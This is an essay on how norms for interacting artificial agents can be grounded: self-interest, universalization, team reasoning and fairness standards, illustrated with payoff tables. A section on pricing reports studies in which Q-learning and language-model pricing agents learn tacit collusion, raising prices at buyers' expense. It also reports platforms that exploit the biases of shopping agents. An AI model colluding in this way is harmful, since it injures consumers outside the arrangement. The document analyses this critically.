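Gauthier proposed that the players redescribe their choice as one between the option that stands out and an option picked at random. If Joe presses red, Sally is certain to match him by pressing red, but has only a one in four chance if she picks at random. If Joe picks at random, her chance is one in four either way. Pressing red is therefore never worse and sometimes better. Gilbert answers that each player has a reason to redescribe the choice this way only if the other does too.

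She thinks salience works for people through an unreasoned pull, which evolution may explain. A machine has such a pull only if its design or training supplies it. Agents can also learn which option to choose by watching earlier rounds to estimate *p*. They will move to High if more than a third of the agents they meet pick it, but to Low if fewer do.

Other philosophers have tried to show that reason can start the process. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, agrees that "hyperrational" agents, which are moved only by utility maximization, are stuck. But he argues that a fully rational agent may form an intention to pick High to give itself a reason to do so, and that a partner who knows of the intention then has a reason too. *Coordination and Hyperrationality* (2018) replies to Gilbert that such agents may coordinate without jointly accepting a principle. Much depends on how each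 agent learns what the other intends. Hi-Lo poses little difficulty for machines that can send messages, because an agent that meant to pick Low would want its partner to pick Low too, and so would have no reason to announce High.

A message helps less in the Stag Hunt. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Even a hunter who intends to hunt hares wants the other to hunt the stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would promise to hunt the stag whatever he meant to do, so the other hunter learns nothing from the promise. Hunting the stag is a hunter's best choice only if he is at least 7/8 sure that the other will hunt it too.

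Public signals can also select an equilibrium. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveys theories that treat a norm as a choreographer who tells each player what to do. A traffic light does this, and it can sustain outcomes that are not equilibria of a single crossing without the light, such as both drivers stopping. Suppose that stopping is worth 1 to a driver, while going is worth 2 if the other driver stops and 0 if both go. A driver who sees red cannot tell whether the other direction has green or red, but stopping is still a best reply if both directions show red no more often than the other direction alone shows green. However, a signal helps only if each driver expects the others to heed it. Lahno concludes that this circle of expectations breaks only if some people have a reason to follow the norm that does not depend on what they expect of others.

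In theory, Gilbert's objection holds for agents that have only rationality and the payoffs to go on. A designer can easily meet it with a line of code that makes every agent pick High. To decide on High, the designer compares the two outcomes for the pair, as team reasoning would have each agent do for itself. That choice is uncontroversial in Hi-Lo, but in the narrow corridor each robot would rather go first, so the choice has a winner and a loser. Lahno points out that a norm can stay stable even when everyone knows that it favours one group. The losing side then has a self-interested reason to comply, but self-interest doesn't explain why the designer should have picked that norm.

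### Strangers who meet once

Suppose a seller's agent in the file exchange has hidden code and an account that is an hour old. It will never meet this buyer again, and no court will pursue so small a sum. The devices of Gauthier, Danielson and Tennenholtz cannot work here, so cheating remains the seller's best reply. A promise does not change this. In rational choice theory, which explains actions by the agent's beliefs and preferences, a promise is "just cheap talk", as Lahno puts it, unless it alters the consequences or the preferences.

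Gold and Colman report that experiments have invariably found many people cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they play only once. Two strangers may therefore earn 2 each where two best-reply machines would earn 1 each. A company that replaces its human buyers with such machines could lose cooperation it did not know it relied on.

The natural response is to create the missing conditions. A marketplace can hold both files until it has checked them, and return a genuine file if the other is worthless. A cheat then gets 1 instead of 3, and its honest partner gets 1 instead of 0. Sending the genuine file is never worse than cheating, and is better whenever the partner is honest. If the marketplace can check only one exchange in five, it can require a deposit. Cheating gains an agent 1, so the agent must stand to lose more than 5 when caught.

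Meeting these conditions takes resources. Mutual honesty is worth only 1 more to each agent than mutual cheating, so a scheme that takes more than 1 from each agent per exchange is worse than no scheme. The roboticist Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, notes that human societies pay for police, courts and prisons to deal with rule-breakers. He also recommends that robots signal that they are trustworthy partners. For example, a self-driving car can slow down in a narrow street to show it is aware that someone may step out. Passers-by can see the car's speed for themselves, but a cheat in an online market can copy any signal that is easy to produce.

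Someone also has to build the checks. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to do so. On an open network, each agent would like the checks to exist and the others to pay for them, so the designer faces the aquifer problem again. The reply therefore works well for platforms that control who enters, but is much weaker for robots that meet on a pavement. Even on a platform, it supports honesty only while the checks work, so a designer who wants an agent to stay honest when they fail needs another basis for the norm.

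### Norms that pay their members and harm everyone else

Two online sellers offer the same product, which costs them 4 a unit. Sixty buyers would pay up to 10 for it and forty more would pay up to 7. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. If the sellers undercut each other until both charge 4, neither makes a profit.

Suppose they instead follow a norm of charging 10 as long as the other does, and returning permanently to 4 after any breach. Each sells 30 units and earns 180 a round. A seller that undercuts by a penny takes all sixty customers and earns almost 360 once, then nothing. Keeping the norm is at least as profitable as undercutting if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the file exchange. Both sellers are above their participation floor and neither gains by departing alone, so the norm meets every condition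 based on self-interest. The sellers together gain 360 a round, but the buyers lose 480, because sixty of them pay 6 more and the other forty go without.

Research on this possibility predates language models. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion, in which independent pricing programs learn to charge more than the competitive price, to around 2015. The best-known demonstration used Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each price earns in each situation and updates those estimates from experience. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs that repeatedly compete on price can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on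 what the programs can observe. Sellers that can see each other's prices can punish a discount, just as agents in the file exchange can punish cheating they can see.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then studied whether pricing agents run by language models reach these prices without being told to collude, and by what mechanism. High prices are only one way to collude. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which profit-seeking language-model firms with lasting memory chose how much of several products to supply. They could divide the market by specialising, without sending one another messages.

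How far these results apply to real markets is uncertain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that most studies have identical or nearly identical agents compete in very simple markets. In its own model, collusion is harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience. Suppose one of the two sellers values each round at only 0.4 of the round before. Keeping the norm is then worth 300 to it and undercutting is worth almost 360, so it undercuts. Buyers cannot be sure that sellers will differ in this way, however, and the use of AI to set prices is spreading. The same paper mentions Delta Airlines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

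The usual reply is to protect outsiders by law, for example with a fine that can bring the sellers' interest back in line with the buyers'. If a regulator detects the high price in one round out of ten, a fine of more than 1,800 per seller outweighs, on average, the 180 that each seller earns in a round. Defining the offence is harder, because a ban on price-fixing agreements does not obviously cover two programs that never agreed on anything. Another option is to control which agents may set prices. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues for certification requirements on these grounds.

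Outsiders might also gain protection through the principals. A seller's owner could tell the agent to treat customers fairly, but an owner who gains 180 a round has little reason to. Buyers could send agents of their own, but these may not protect them either. *Institutional AI* describes work from 2026, which it attributes to Affonso, in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. This harmed consumers without any explicit agreement against them.

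People who have nothing to offer are even worse off. For example, the quota that suits the five farms best might dry up the spring of a village downstream. The village has no pump, so it can neither promise restraint nor threaten to over-pump, and no controller gains by giving it a share. McClennen (1998), in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, holds that even when all parties have something to bargain with, terms that reflect the power to threaten tend to cause conflict that harms them all. That gives the farms a selfish reason to treat one another moderately, but it doesn't help the village, which cannot start a conflict that the farms need to fear.

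This is the most serious of the five objections. Law can make it in the sellers' interest to spare the buyers, and in the farms' interest to spare the village, but only after somebody has decided that the buyers' and the village's losses matter. The sellers could not have reached that decision by considering only their own interest.

### Reasons and incentives

Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, use the example of a cyclist to show that a norm affects how an agent plans, as well as ruling out certain actions. The cyclist leaves home early for a meeting so that she has time to obey the traffic rules on the way. The social scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on simulated societies, likewise held that a norm works as a reason for an agent and not only as an incentive. On this view, a theory stated only in terms of payoffs leaves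 out what makes a rule a norm.

Lahno argues the point from within rational choice theory. Its models include beliefs about what is or will be the case, but not the thought that something should be the case. In his view, Bicchieri's normative expectations do not supply that thought, because a belief that others think I ought to comply is still a belief about a fact. He also argues on empirical grounds that compliance is much more stable than it would be if norms rested on payoffs alone, since it should then collapse as soon as enough people noticed that they could gain by breaking the rule.

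Rational choice theorists can reply by including norm-following in the payoffs. In Bicchieri's formula, as Lahno presents it, when one player breaks a norm, both players' payoffs fall by an amount proportional to the largest loss the breach causes anyone. In the file exchange, a lone cheat causes its partner a loss of 2. If each player gives that loss a weight of 1, the cheat's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the victim's from 0 to −2.

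| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

For any weight above 1/2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. At a weight of 1, cooperating is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to cooperate. The players therefore face another problem of selecting an equilibrium, with the same difficulty that Gilbert identified.

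The reply may also make the theory empty. For any pattern of play, even the rule under which A always sends the genuine file and B never does, a theorist can give every agent a payoff of 1 if all of them follow the pattern and 0 if anyone departs from it. Nobody can then gain by departing. If theorists may adjust payoffs this freely, the claim that norms rest on self-interest explains no norm, because it fits every possible one.

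The claim regains content if the theorist fixes the payoffs in one situation and uses them to predict another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Lahno reports that proposers usually offer between 40% and 50% and that responders reject much smaller offers. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explain this by subtracting from a player's payoff the gap between the two players' payoffs, multiplied by a weight. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 would have been 6 behind if she had accepted, so her weight must be above 1/3. The model then predicts that she will also refuse 1 out of 10, and it is wrong about her if she accepts.

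The test has limits, though, because the model leaves open how a situation sets the weights. Lahno expects people to behave differently when the 10 is a bonus the proposer has earned than when it is the responder's bonus and the proposer is only passing it on. The sums are the same in both cases, so the weights would have to differ.

Theorists who accept such tests can therefore legitimately put norms into the payoffs to predict behaviour. Doing so doesn't explain where the norms' weights come from, which was much of the critics' complaint. The reply is stronger for machines with an explicit objective, where an engineer can look up the weight, than for language-model agents, which have no such number.

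The difference between a reason and an incentive also matters in practice. Lahno notes that once the theory represents all motives as payoffs, it no longer distinguishes fear of sanctions from habit or a sense of obligation. An agent that complies to avoid a fine and an agent whose planning takes the rule as given may behave identically in every test where fines are likely. Their behavior differs when nobody is checking, so a developer who wants to know which kind of agent it has built should also test it under those conditions.

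### Interests that somebody designed

Designers built the agents in all these calculations and can change what counts as a payoff for them. For example, the rule under which A always sends a genuine file and B never does leaves A below its participation floor. The designer can fix this by changing the rule or by changing A's objective. If A's new objective is to maximize B's payoff, A scores 3 under the rule and 1 when both defect. The rule is now above A's floor and self-enforcing, but A's owner still receives worthless files.

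An appeal to the agent's own interest therefore assumes what it needs to justify, because the designer had to choose the agent's objective, and a selfish one needs defending as much as any other. Kuipers concludes that if machines are to act on decision criteria that people design, it would be prudent to design criteria that lead the machines to act well. He notes that utility could in principle cover the welfare of everyone in society, but this is far harder to implement, and researchers in AI and robotics seldom propose it seriously. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) looks for moral kinds of equilibrium that are simple enough to implement in computational agents. If this succeeds, ease of engineering will be a weaker reason for choosing narrow self-interest.

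Defenders of self-interest can answer that nobody designed the principals' interests. A farmer needs water for her crop whatever objective her controller has, and A's owner wanted a genuine file. The exploitative rule is still just as bad when measured by the owner's payoff. This answer is largely right, and it both gives the calculations a fixed starting point and shows what was wrong with rewriting A.

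But a principal does not always do best by giving its agent its own preferences. Suppose the two robots in the narrow corridor have different owners, and a light gives each robot priority half the time, so each owner averages 1.5. If one owner sends a stubborn robot that never waits, the other robot's best reply is to wait every time, which gives the first owner 2 and the second 1. If both owners send stubborn robots, the robots block each other and both owners get 0, so an owner does better to send a flexible robot against a stubborn one. The owners are therefore playing a game of Chicken when they choose their robots' objectives, and they need a norm about what kind of robot they may send.

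The problems of selection, strangers and outsiders also arise among principals, who can settle on a bad equilibrium, cheat someone they will never meet again or profit at the expense of people who have no agent. Some machines also serve several principals at once. A household robot may serve a parent who wants the music off and a teenager who wants it on. Someone has to decide how to weigh their wishes against each other before anyone can check whether a norm serves the robot's principals, and neither person's self-interest is enough to decide that.

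## Resting a norm on wider principles

A designer who makes every agent pick High in the Hi-Lo game has compared the outcomes for the pair, not only for one agent. Several theories turn that kind of comparison into a general rule. Besides universalization, they include team reasoning and social rationality. In team reasoning, an agent works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does its part. In social rationality, an agent counts the group's gains and losses along with its own. All three theories favour sending the genuine file in the file exchange. They differ on what agents should do when they need to take different actions, and all three have problems when some agents follow no principle.

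### Universalization and superrationality

The economist John Roemer developed the best-known formal version of universalization, called Kantian equilibrium. It is a pattern of play in which no agent would prefer that everyone changed their actions in the same way, whereas a Nash equilibrium considers only changes by one agent at a time. When actions are quantities, such as litres of water pumped, Roemer considers changes by a common factor (everyone pumps a tenth less) or by a common amount (everyone pumps 100 litres less). When there are only a few options, the simplest common change is for everyone to switch to the same one.

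In the file exchange, mutual cheating fails this test because each agent would do better if both switched to honesty. The case where only A cheats also fails, because B would rather both sent the genuine file. Mutual honesty passes because both agents would lose if both switched to cheating. The agents don't have to care about each other for this to work. Each still judges outcomes by its own payoff, and only the change it imagines is different.

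The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recommended the same choice for another reason, which he called superrationality. A and B face the same problem, both are fully rational, and both know this. If the problem has one rational answer, both will reach it. Then either both send the genuine file or both cheat, and A does better if both send it.

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* points out that the two theories share a mathematical definition but justify it differently. Superrationality rests on a claim about what B will do. If A learns that B is an old program that always cheats, the argument no longer holds, and A should cheat too. A Kantian agent ranks its actions only by what would happen if everyone took them, so information about B does not affect its choice.

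Hofstadter's claim is hard to apply to people, who seldom know that others reason exactly as they do. It is easier to defend for machines, because two copies of one program, given the same input and no random element, will produce the same output. If the agents come from different companies, someone would have to check whether they reason alike.

### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed team reasoning, in which an agent asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" The agent scores every combination of actions by how good it is for the team, finds the one with the highest score, and plays its own part in it.

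In Hi-Lo, the team's total is 4 if both agents pick High, 2 if both pick Low and 0 if they differ, so each agent picks High. This procedure avoids the circle that Gilbert described because an agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will pick. Some of the circle remains, because it makes sense for an agent to play its part only if its partner is likely enough to be reasoning for the same team.

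Universalization also leads to High, but the two theories give different results in the narrow corridor. If both robots enter, or both wait, each gets 0, so no single action is worth universalizing. Team reasoning can support having one robot enter while the other waits, for a total of 3. It doesn't determine which robot should go first, since both orders give the same total.

The team's score is also largely open. Bacharach required only that an outcome score higher if it is better for some members and worse for none. Suppose the score counts B's payoff ten times and A's once. Mutual honesty then scores 22, while A sending the genuine file and B cheating scores 30, so A's part is to let itself be cheated. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* points out more generally that if an outcome cannot be improved for one member without making another worse off, some team score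 will justify it. Team reasoning therefore explains how members of a group can act on a shared aim, but not how much each member should count.

### Counting the group's gains and losses

In 1997, the computer scientists Jennings and Campos proposed a principle of social rationality, under which an agent may take an action if the combined benefit to the agent and its society exceeds their combined loss. The principle permits sending the genuine file, since the sender loses 1 and the receiver gains 2. It forbids over-pumping, since one farm gains 5 but the five farms together lose 10.

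Whether a norm passes can depend on who belongs to the society. The two sellers' norm of charging 10 passes if the society includes only the sellers, but not if it also includes the buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain.

David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, object that Jennings and Campos's principle merely moves the utility calculation up a level. The computer scientist Allen Newell had described agents at a "knowledge level", by what they know and want, without saying how they compute. Jennings and Campos placed a "social level" above it to describe societies in the same way, yet their principle tells each agent what to calculate. The critics add that maximizing utility takes a lot of computation, and that the principle gives agents one fixed aim, which they can't set aside for a competing goal, as a company does when it buys a newspaper at a loss for prestige.

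Their own proposal is a set of principles about goals. For example, an agent may adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions will achieve that goal, or if it depends on the other for something it wants. Goals are easier than utilities to state and to recognise in others, which helps when agents come from many developers. But this preliminary set assumes that the agents' goals don't conflict. Each of the five farms wants to water its crop, and a controller that adopts its neighbours' goals still has to decide how much water to give up. The objection is fair as a point about levels of description, but designers most need a norm where interests conflict, and there they have to weigh gains and losses in some way.

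### Twenty agents and one prize

Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma is a harder test of universalization. Each of twenty agents may apply for a prize, and an agent wins only if it is the sole applicant. Nobody wins if all of them apply or if none do.

The agents can do better with a rule that includes chance. If each applies with probability *p*, a given agent wins when it applies and the other nineteen do not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^19. This is highest when *p* is 1/20, where each agent's chance of winning is 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 1.9%. Somebody then wins the prize in about 38% of cases, nobody applies in about 36%, and two or more agents apply in the remaining 26%.

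The agents can avoid this waste by sharing a random number. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 19 at random, and they all announce their numbers at the same time. They divide the sum by 20, and the remainder determines which one agent may apply.

| Rule | Each agent's chance of winning | Chance that someone wins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies, or nobody does | 0 | 0 |
| Each applies with probability 1/20 | 1.9% | 38% |
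| A shared random number names one applicant | 5% | 100% |

The rules also differ in how much an agent can gain by breaking them. If the other nineteen each apply with probability 1/20, an agent that applies for certain wins 38% of the time instead of 1.9%. If all twenty reason this way, they all apply and nobody wins. Under the shared number, an agent that is not selected gains nothing by applying, because the selected agent will apply too. It could still apply out of spite, so that nobody wins.

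With a shared number, one agent applies and nineteen hold back, so they don't appear to be doing the same thing. Gabriel Istrate's answer, in *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, is that they are all running the same program. He defines a Kantian program equilibrium by three conditions:

- All agents run one common program.
- The program produces only outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.
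- No other common program meeting these conditions gives some agents a higher average payoff and none a lower one.

The program must also treat the agents as interchangeable. Otherwise "agent 1 sends the genuine file and agent 2 cheats" would count as a common program, since both agents can run that text. A program for the file exchange can therefore have just one agent cheat only if the cheat is picked at random. Each agent then averages 1.5, compared with 2 from mutual honesty, so the honest program is better. If a lone cheat got 5 instead of 3, the random program would average 2.5 and would be better than the honest one. Universalizing a program can thus permit exploitation that universalizing an action would rule out, as long as each agent is equally likely to be the victim.

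### A mixture of egoism and universalization

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that is partly selfish and partly Kantian. If it chooses *x* and its partner chooses *y*, its utility is

(1 − *k*) × (its payoff from *x* against *y*) + *k* × (its payoff if both chose *x*).

The degree of morality, *k*, runs from 0 for a pure egoist to 1 for a pure Kantian. The formula gives these utilities in the file exchange:

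| | Partner sends the genuine file | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Send the genuine file | 2 | 2*k* |
| Cheat | 3 − 2*k* | 1 |

Against an honest partner, sending the genuine file is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*k*, so *k* must be at least 1/2. Against a cheat, the condition is 2*k* ≥ 1, which gives the same threshold. When *k* is above 1/2, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does.

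Such an agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when *k* is below 1, as the table shows. Istrate, citing Alger and Weibull, wrongly writes that it behaves like a pure egoist in this game unless *k* equals 1. Alger and Weibull themselves show cooperation increasing with *k*. In their example, the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. Agents with *k* up to 1/4 always defect, those with *k* of 2/3 or more always cooperate, and those in between cooperate with a probability that increases from 0 to 1. Istrate makes the same claim about constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it does hold for symmetric ones. When both players make the same choice in a symmetric constant-sum game, they split the total equally whatever the choice is, so the moral part of the formula favours no action.

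For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) has the agent imagine that each of the others switches to its strategy with probability *k*. An irrigation controller that over-pumps gains its farm 3, but it imagines 4*k* more over-pumpers, each of which reduces its farm's payoff by 2. It therefore keeps to the quota when 8*k* is at least 3, which gives a threshold of 3/8. Both thresholds, 1/2 and 3/8, equal the chances of meeting again that were needed for permanent retaliation to sustain restraint in the same games. A designer can therefore get the same restraint either from agents that expect to meet again or from agents with a sufficiently high *k*.

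Partial morality can help in Hi-Lo, whereas altruism, in which an agent adds some share of its partner's payoff to its own, does not. A partly Kantian agent facing a partner that picks Low gets a utility of 2*k* from High and 1 from Low. If *k* is above 1/2, it picks High whatever its partner does, so two such agents cannot both end up picking Low.

In other games, universalizing helps nobody. Suppose a fully Kantian robot meets a stubborn robot that always enters the narrow corridor. The Kantian robot enters half the time, because that is the best rule for both to follow independently. They block each other in half their meetings, and on average the Kantian robot gets 0.5 and the stubborn one gets 1. An egoist would wait, and both robots would do better. Alger and Weibull discuss a game of this type, which they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In it, the people of an imaginary country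 would rather have an egoist visit than a Kantian.

### Acting as if one controlled the others

The social theorist Jon Elster argues that Kantian optimization is a form of magical thinking, because A acts as if its honesty could make B honest when A cannot control B's choice. The economist Robert Frank calls the same idea voodoo causation.

Istrate replies that people do reason this way, whether or not they should. He cites experiments in which people often judged an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. These results are a good reason to include universalization in a model of human behaviour, but they give a designer no reason to build it into a machine.

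A better reply is that the agent need not believe anything false. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* uses the probability that others will switch only to represent the consumer's preferences. She may know that nobody will copy her and still prefer to act as she would want everyone to act. On this reading, *k* is a value, like a concern for fairness, and the charge of magical thinking applies only to superrationality, which does predict what others will do.

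The objection also has little force against a designer who supplies all the agents. Someone who programs all twenty applicants in the Platonia Dilemma chooses what all of them will do, and so has to compare rules by what happens when everyone follows them. If ten companies supply two agents each, every company controls only its own pair. A language model's prompt or training may lead it to universalize, but the other eighteen agents will do whatever their own companies have arranged.

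### Exploitation by egoists

A cheat can exploit a Kantian agent just as it exploits an unconditional cooperator, and it can also exploit a partly Kantian agent whose *k* is high enough for cooperation. In Alger and Weibull's model, the degree of morality that resists invasion depends on how often agents meet others of their own type. Under technical conditions that include a unique best reply, the stable *k* equals the probability that an agent of a given type meets that type, minus the probability that an agent of another type does. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their values from their parents, and 1/4 for half-siblings. When agents meet at random, it is 0. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that this leaves only egoists.

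If owners tend to copy the agents that earn the most, an open marketplace that pairs agents at random will probably come to favour egoists in the same way. With the payoffs of the file exchange, honesty would need a difference of at least 1/2, for instance in a market that matches half of its agents with others from the same developer.

Another reply changes the test that the Kantian applies. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study two agents that contribute to a common good. Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to each agent, and contributing *x* units costs the contributor *x*²/2. An egoist contributes 1 unit whatever its partner does. A Kantian contributes an amount at which it would not gain if both contributions were scaled by the same factor. Two Kantians therefore contribute 2 units each. A Kantian paired with an egoist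 contributes about 1.62 units and ends up worse off than if it had been an egoist too.

In Sloev and Lianos's version, a Kantian imagines scaling only the part of each contribution that exceeds the egoist's level. An egoist's excess is zero and stays zero when scaled. A Kantian paired with an egoist therefore imagines only its own excess changing, finds that it would do better without that excess, and contributes 1 unit as well. Two Kantians still have an excess to scale and can reach 2 units each.

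| Pairing | Payoffs when the test scales whole contributions | Payoffs when it scales only the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Kantian and egoist | 1.31, 2.12 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Two egoists | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

With the new test, a Kantian never does worse than an egoist would in its place, and it does better whenever it meets another Kantian. However, the Kantian has to know what its partner contributes. Two Kantians who both contribute 1 unit also pass the test, and Sloev and Lianos assume that two Kantians will settle on the better outcome. The agents therefore again face the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

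Istrate proposes a more direct solution. If agents can read one another's programs, each can run the Kantian program only when all the others do. If they can't, they can submit their programs to a mediator. If every agent has submitted the Kantian program, the mediator runs it for all of them. Otherwise, it plays each agent's selfish best reply.

A rule made conditional in this way rests on both universalization and self-interest. Readable programs leave open which pattern of play the agents settle on, so the agents use universalization to choose one. Self-interest then gives them a reason to keep to it. But this requires either readable code or a trusted mediator. The seller's agent with hidden code and an hour-old account offers neither, so an agent that is honest with such a seller must be prepared to lose by it.

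### Finding the best rule, and clashing over it

Finding the best rule in the Platonia Dilemma takes a line of calculus, but it can be very hard in games with more options. Istrate proves that even for two agents in a symmetric game, it is NP-hard to decide whether some common random rule gives each agent at least a given payoff. No known method solves every NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

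His proof uses a game played on a network, such as a map of who knows whom. Two agents each name a person without consulting the other. Both get 1 if the people they name know each other, and 0 if they don't or if both name the same person. The best shared rule is to pick at random from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has four members, each agent averages 3/4, because they name the same person a quarter of the time. Anyone who could always find the best payoff could therefore also find the size of the largest group, which is a famously hard problem.

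The result concerns the worst case, and many practical games are easier. In a symmetric coordination game, where agents get nothing unless they match, the best rule is to choose the option with the highest payoff. Shared randomness also helps. Two agents who can toss a coin together need only find the pair of actions with the largest total payoff and let the coin assign the roles. In the network game, any two people who know each other form such a pair. Istrate also offers substitutes that a computer can find efficiently, such as maximizing the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent.

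When several rules tie for best, agents that each follow one of them can still clash. In the wide corridor, "keep left" and "keep right" both pass the Kantian test, but if each robot picks one at random, they get past each other only half the time. With *r* equally good options and *n* agents who get nothing unless all of them match, the chance of a match is 1/*r*^(*n* − 1), and Istrate shows that the loss can be no worse than this. With two options and twenty agents, the expected payoff falls by a factor of 2^19, or more than 500,000. Since every option satisfies the principle equally well, the agents also need a convention or a shared signal.

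### What counts as the same action

So far the agents have been alike. When they differ, the same action may not suit them all. Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, quotes a Woody Allen parody in which Kant tells diners to order as if for every human being on earth, although the man at the next table may not eat guacamole. Kordonis therefore universalizes a strategy, which assigns an action to each position, instead of a single action. "Enter if loaded, wait if empty" is one strategy for both robots in the narrow corridor, but they act differently under it whenever only one of them carries a load.

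An agent also has to decide from whose point of view a strategy is best. A loaded robot, for example, would accept "loaded robots go first" as a universal rule. Kordonis has the agent choose behind a veil of ignorance, as if it didn't know which position it would occupy. The agent then has to compare gains and losses across positions, and depending on its attitude to risk, it reaches either the utilitarian answer or John Rawls's.

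Roemer's method of scaling everyone's contribution has a related difficulty. Itai Sher objected in 2020 that relabelling the actions can change a Kantian equilibrium even when every payoff stays the same, whereas such relabelling never changes a Nash equilibrium. Roemer accepted this and answered that part of the moral content of his theory lies in finding the right description of what the parties do in common.

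Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, show how much the description can matter. Two countries cut their emissions, and both benefit from the total cut, but country 1 can do it more cheaply. "What if we all did 10% more?" can mean 10% larger cuts or 10% more spending. Either reading gives more abatement than the Nash equilibrium, but they divide the benefit differently:

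| | Total cut | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Scaling the size of the cuts | 3.71 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Scaling the spending | 3.70 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

If the two countries were identical, both readings would give the same result, so the problem does not appear in the simplest examples. Sloev and Lianos's figures show that each country has a motive to argue for one reading, since country 1 does better when they scale the cuts and country 2 when they scale the spending. Sloev and Lianos do not suggest that the parties manipulate the scale. The five farms would have the same dispute if their fields differed in size or their crops in value. "Everyone should pump a tenth less" and "everyone should give up a tenth of their income" are both sincere attempts to universalize, and a designer who picks between them is deciding how much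 each farm loses.

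## Choosing a division when standards of fairness differ

The five farmers may all want a quota and still disagree about whose income it should reduce. Such disputes arise whenever several arrangements would be stable and each favours a different party. In an example from Istrate's *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, two agents each choose B (a Bach concert) or S (a Stravinsky concert). If both choose B, agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, they get 3 and 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Agent 1 is the keener music lover and gets more from either concert.

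Meeting at either concert is self-enforcing, and so consistent with self-interest, because an agent that switches alone gets 0. Neither outcome is a Kantian equilibrium, because agent 2 would prefer that both switch away from B, and agent 1 would prefer that both switch away from S.

### Three standards and three answers

The utilitarian choice is B, because it has the larger total, 7 against 5. The Rawlsian or egalitarian choice is S, because the worse-off agent, agent 2, gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which is 0 here. If a lottery selects B with probability *p*, agent 1 averages 3 + 3*p* and agent 2 averages 2 − *p*. The product is 6 + 3*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 1/2. Under the Nash solution, the agents should therefore toss a coin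 that both can see.

| Standard | Choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Best result for the worse-off | S | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Nash bargaining solution | Even lottery | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6.75 |

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That rule also leads to the even lottery, where each agent gets three quarters of its best payoff. Gauthier's rule for dividing gains gives the same result as theirs when there are two parties.

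These answers depend on the units. Suppose someone records agent 1's payoffs in units three times as large. B then gives the agents 2 and 1, and S gives them 1 and 2. B and S now have equal totals, and the even lottery is now the best option for the worse-off agent, although nothing about the concerts has changed. The Nash solution is the even lottery in either set of units. This makes it attractive when the principals' payoffs have no common measure, as when one agent buys vaccines and the other trades for profit. If the payoffs are sums of money, a designer has less reason to give up comparing them across agents.

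Two agents can fail to agree on a division even when each is willing to accept less on principle. Suppose agent 1's designer believes in helping the worse-off, while agent 2's designer believes in maximizing the total. Agent 1 chooses S, though agreeing on S would give it 3 less than agreeing on B. Agent 2 chooses B, though agreeing on B would give it 1 less than agreeing on S. Because their choices differ, both get 0. Talking beforehand would reveal the disagreement, but the agents would still need a way to decide which standard to follow.

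### A floor first, then a principle

One approach combines individual rationality with a wider principle. Each agent must do at least as well by joining an arrangement as by refusing it. Many arrangements usually meet this condition, and the wider principle determines which of them to use. Under a principle alone, an agent may be required to join an arrangement that it would do better to refuse.

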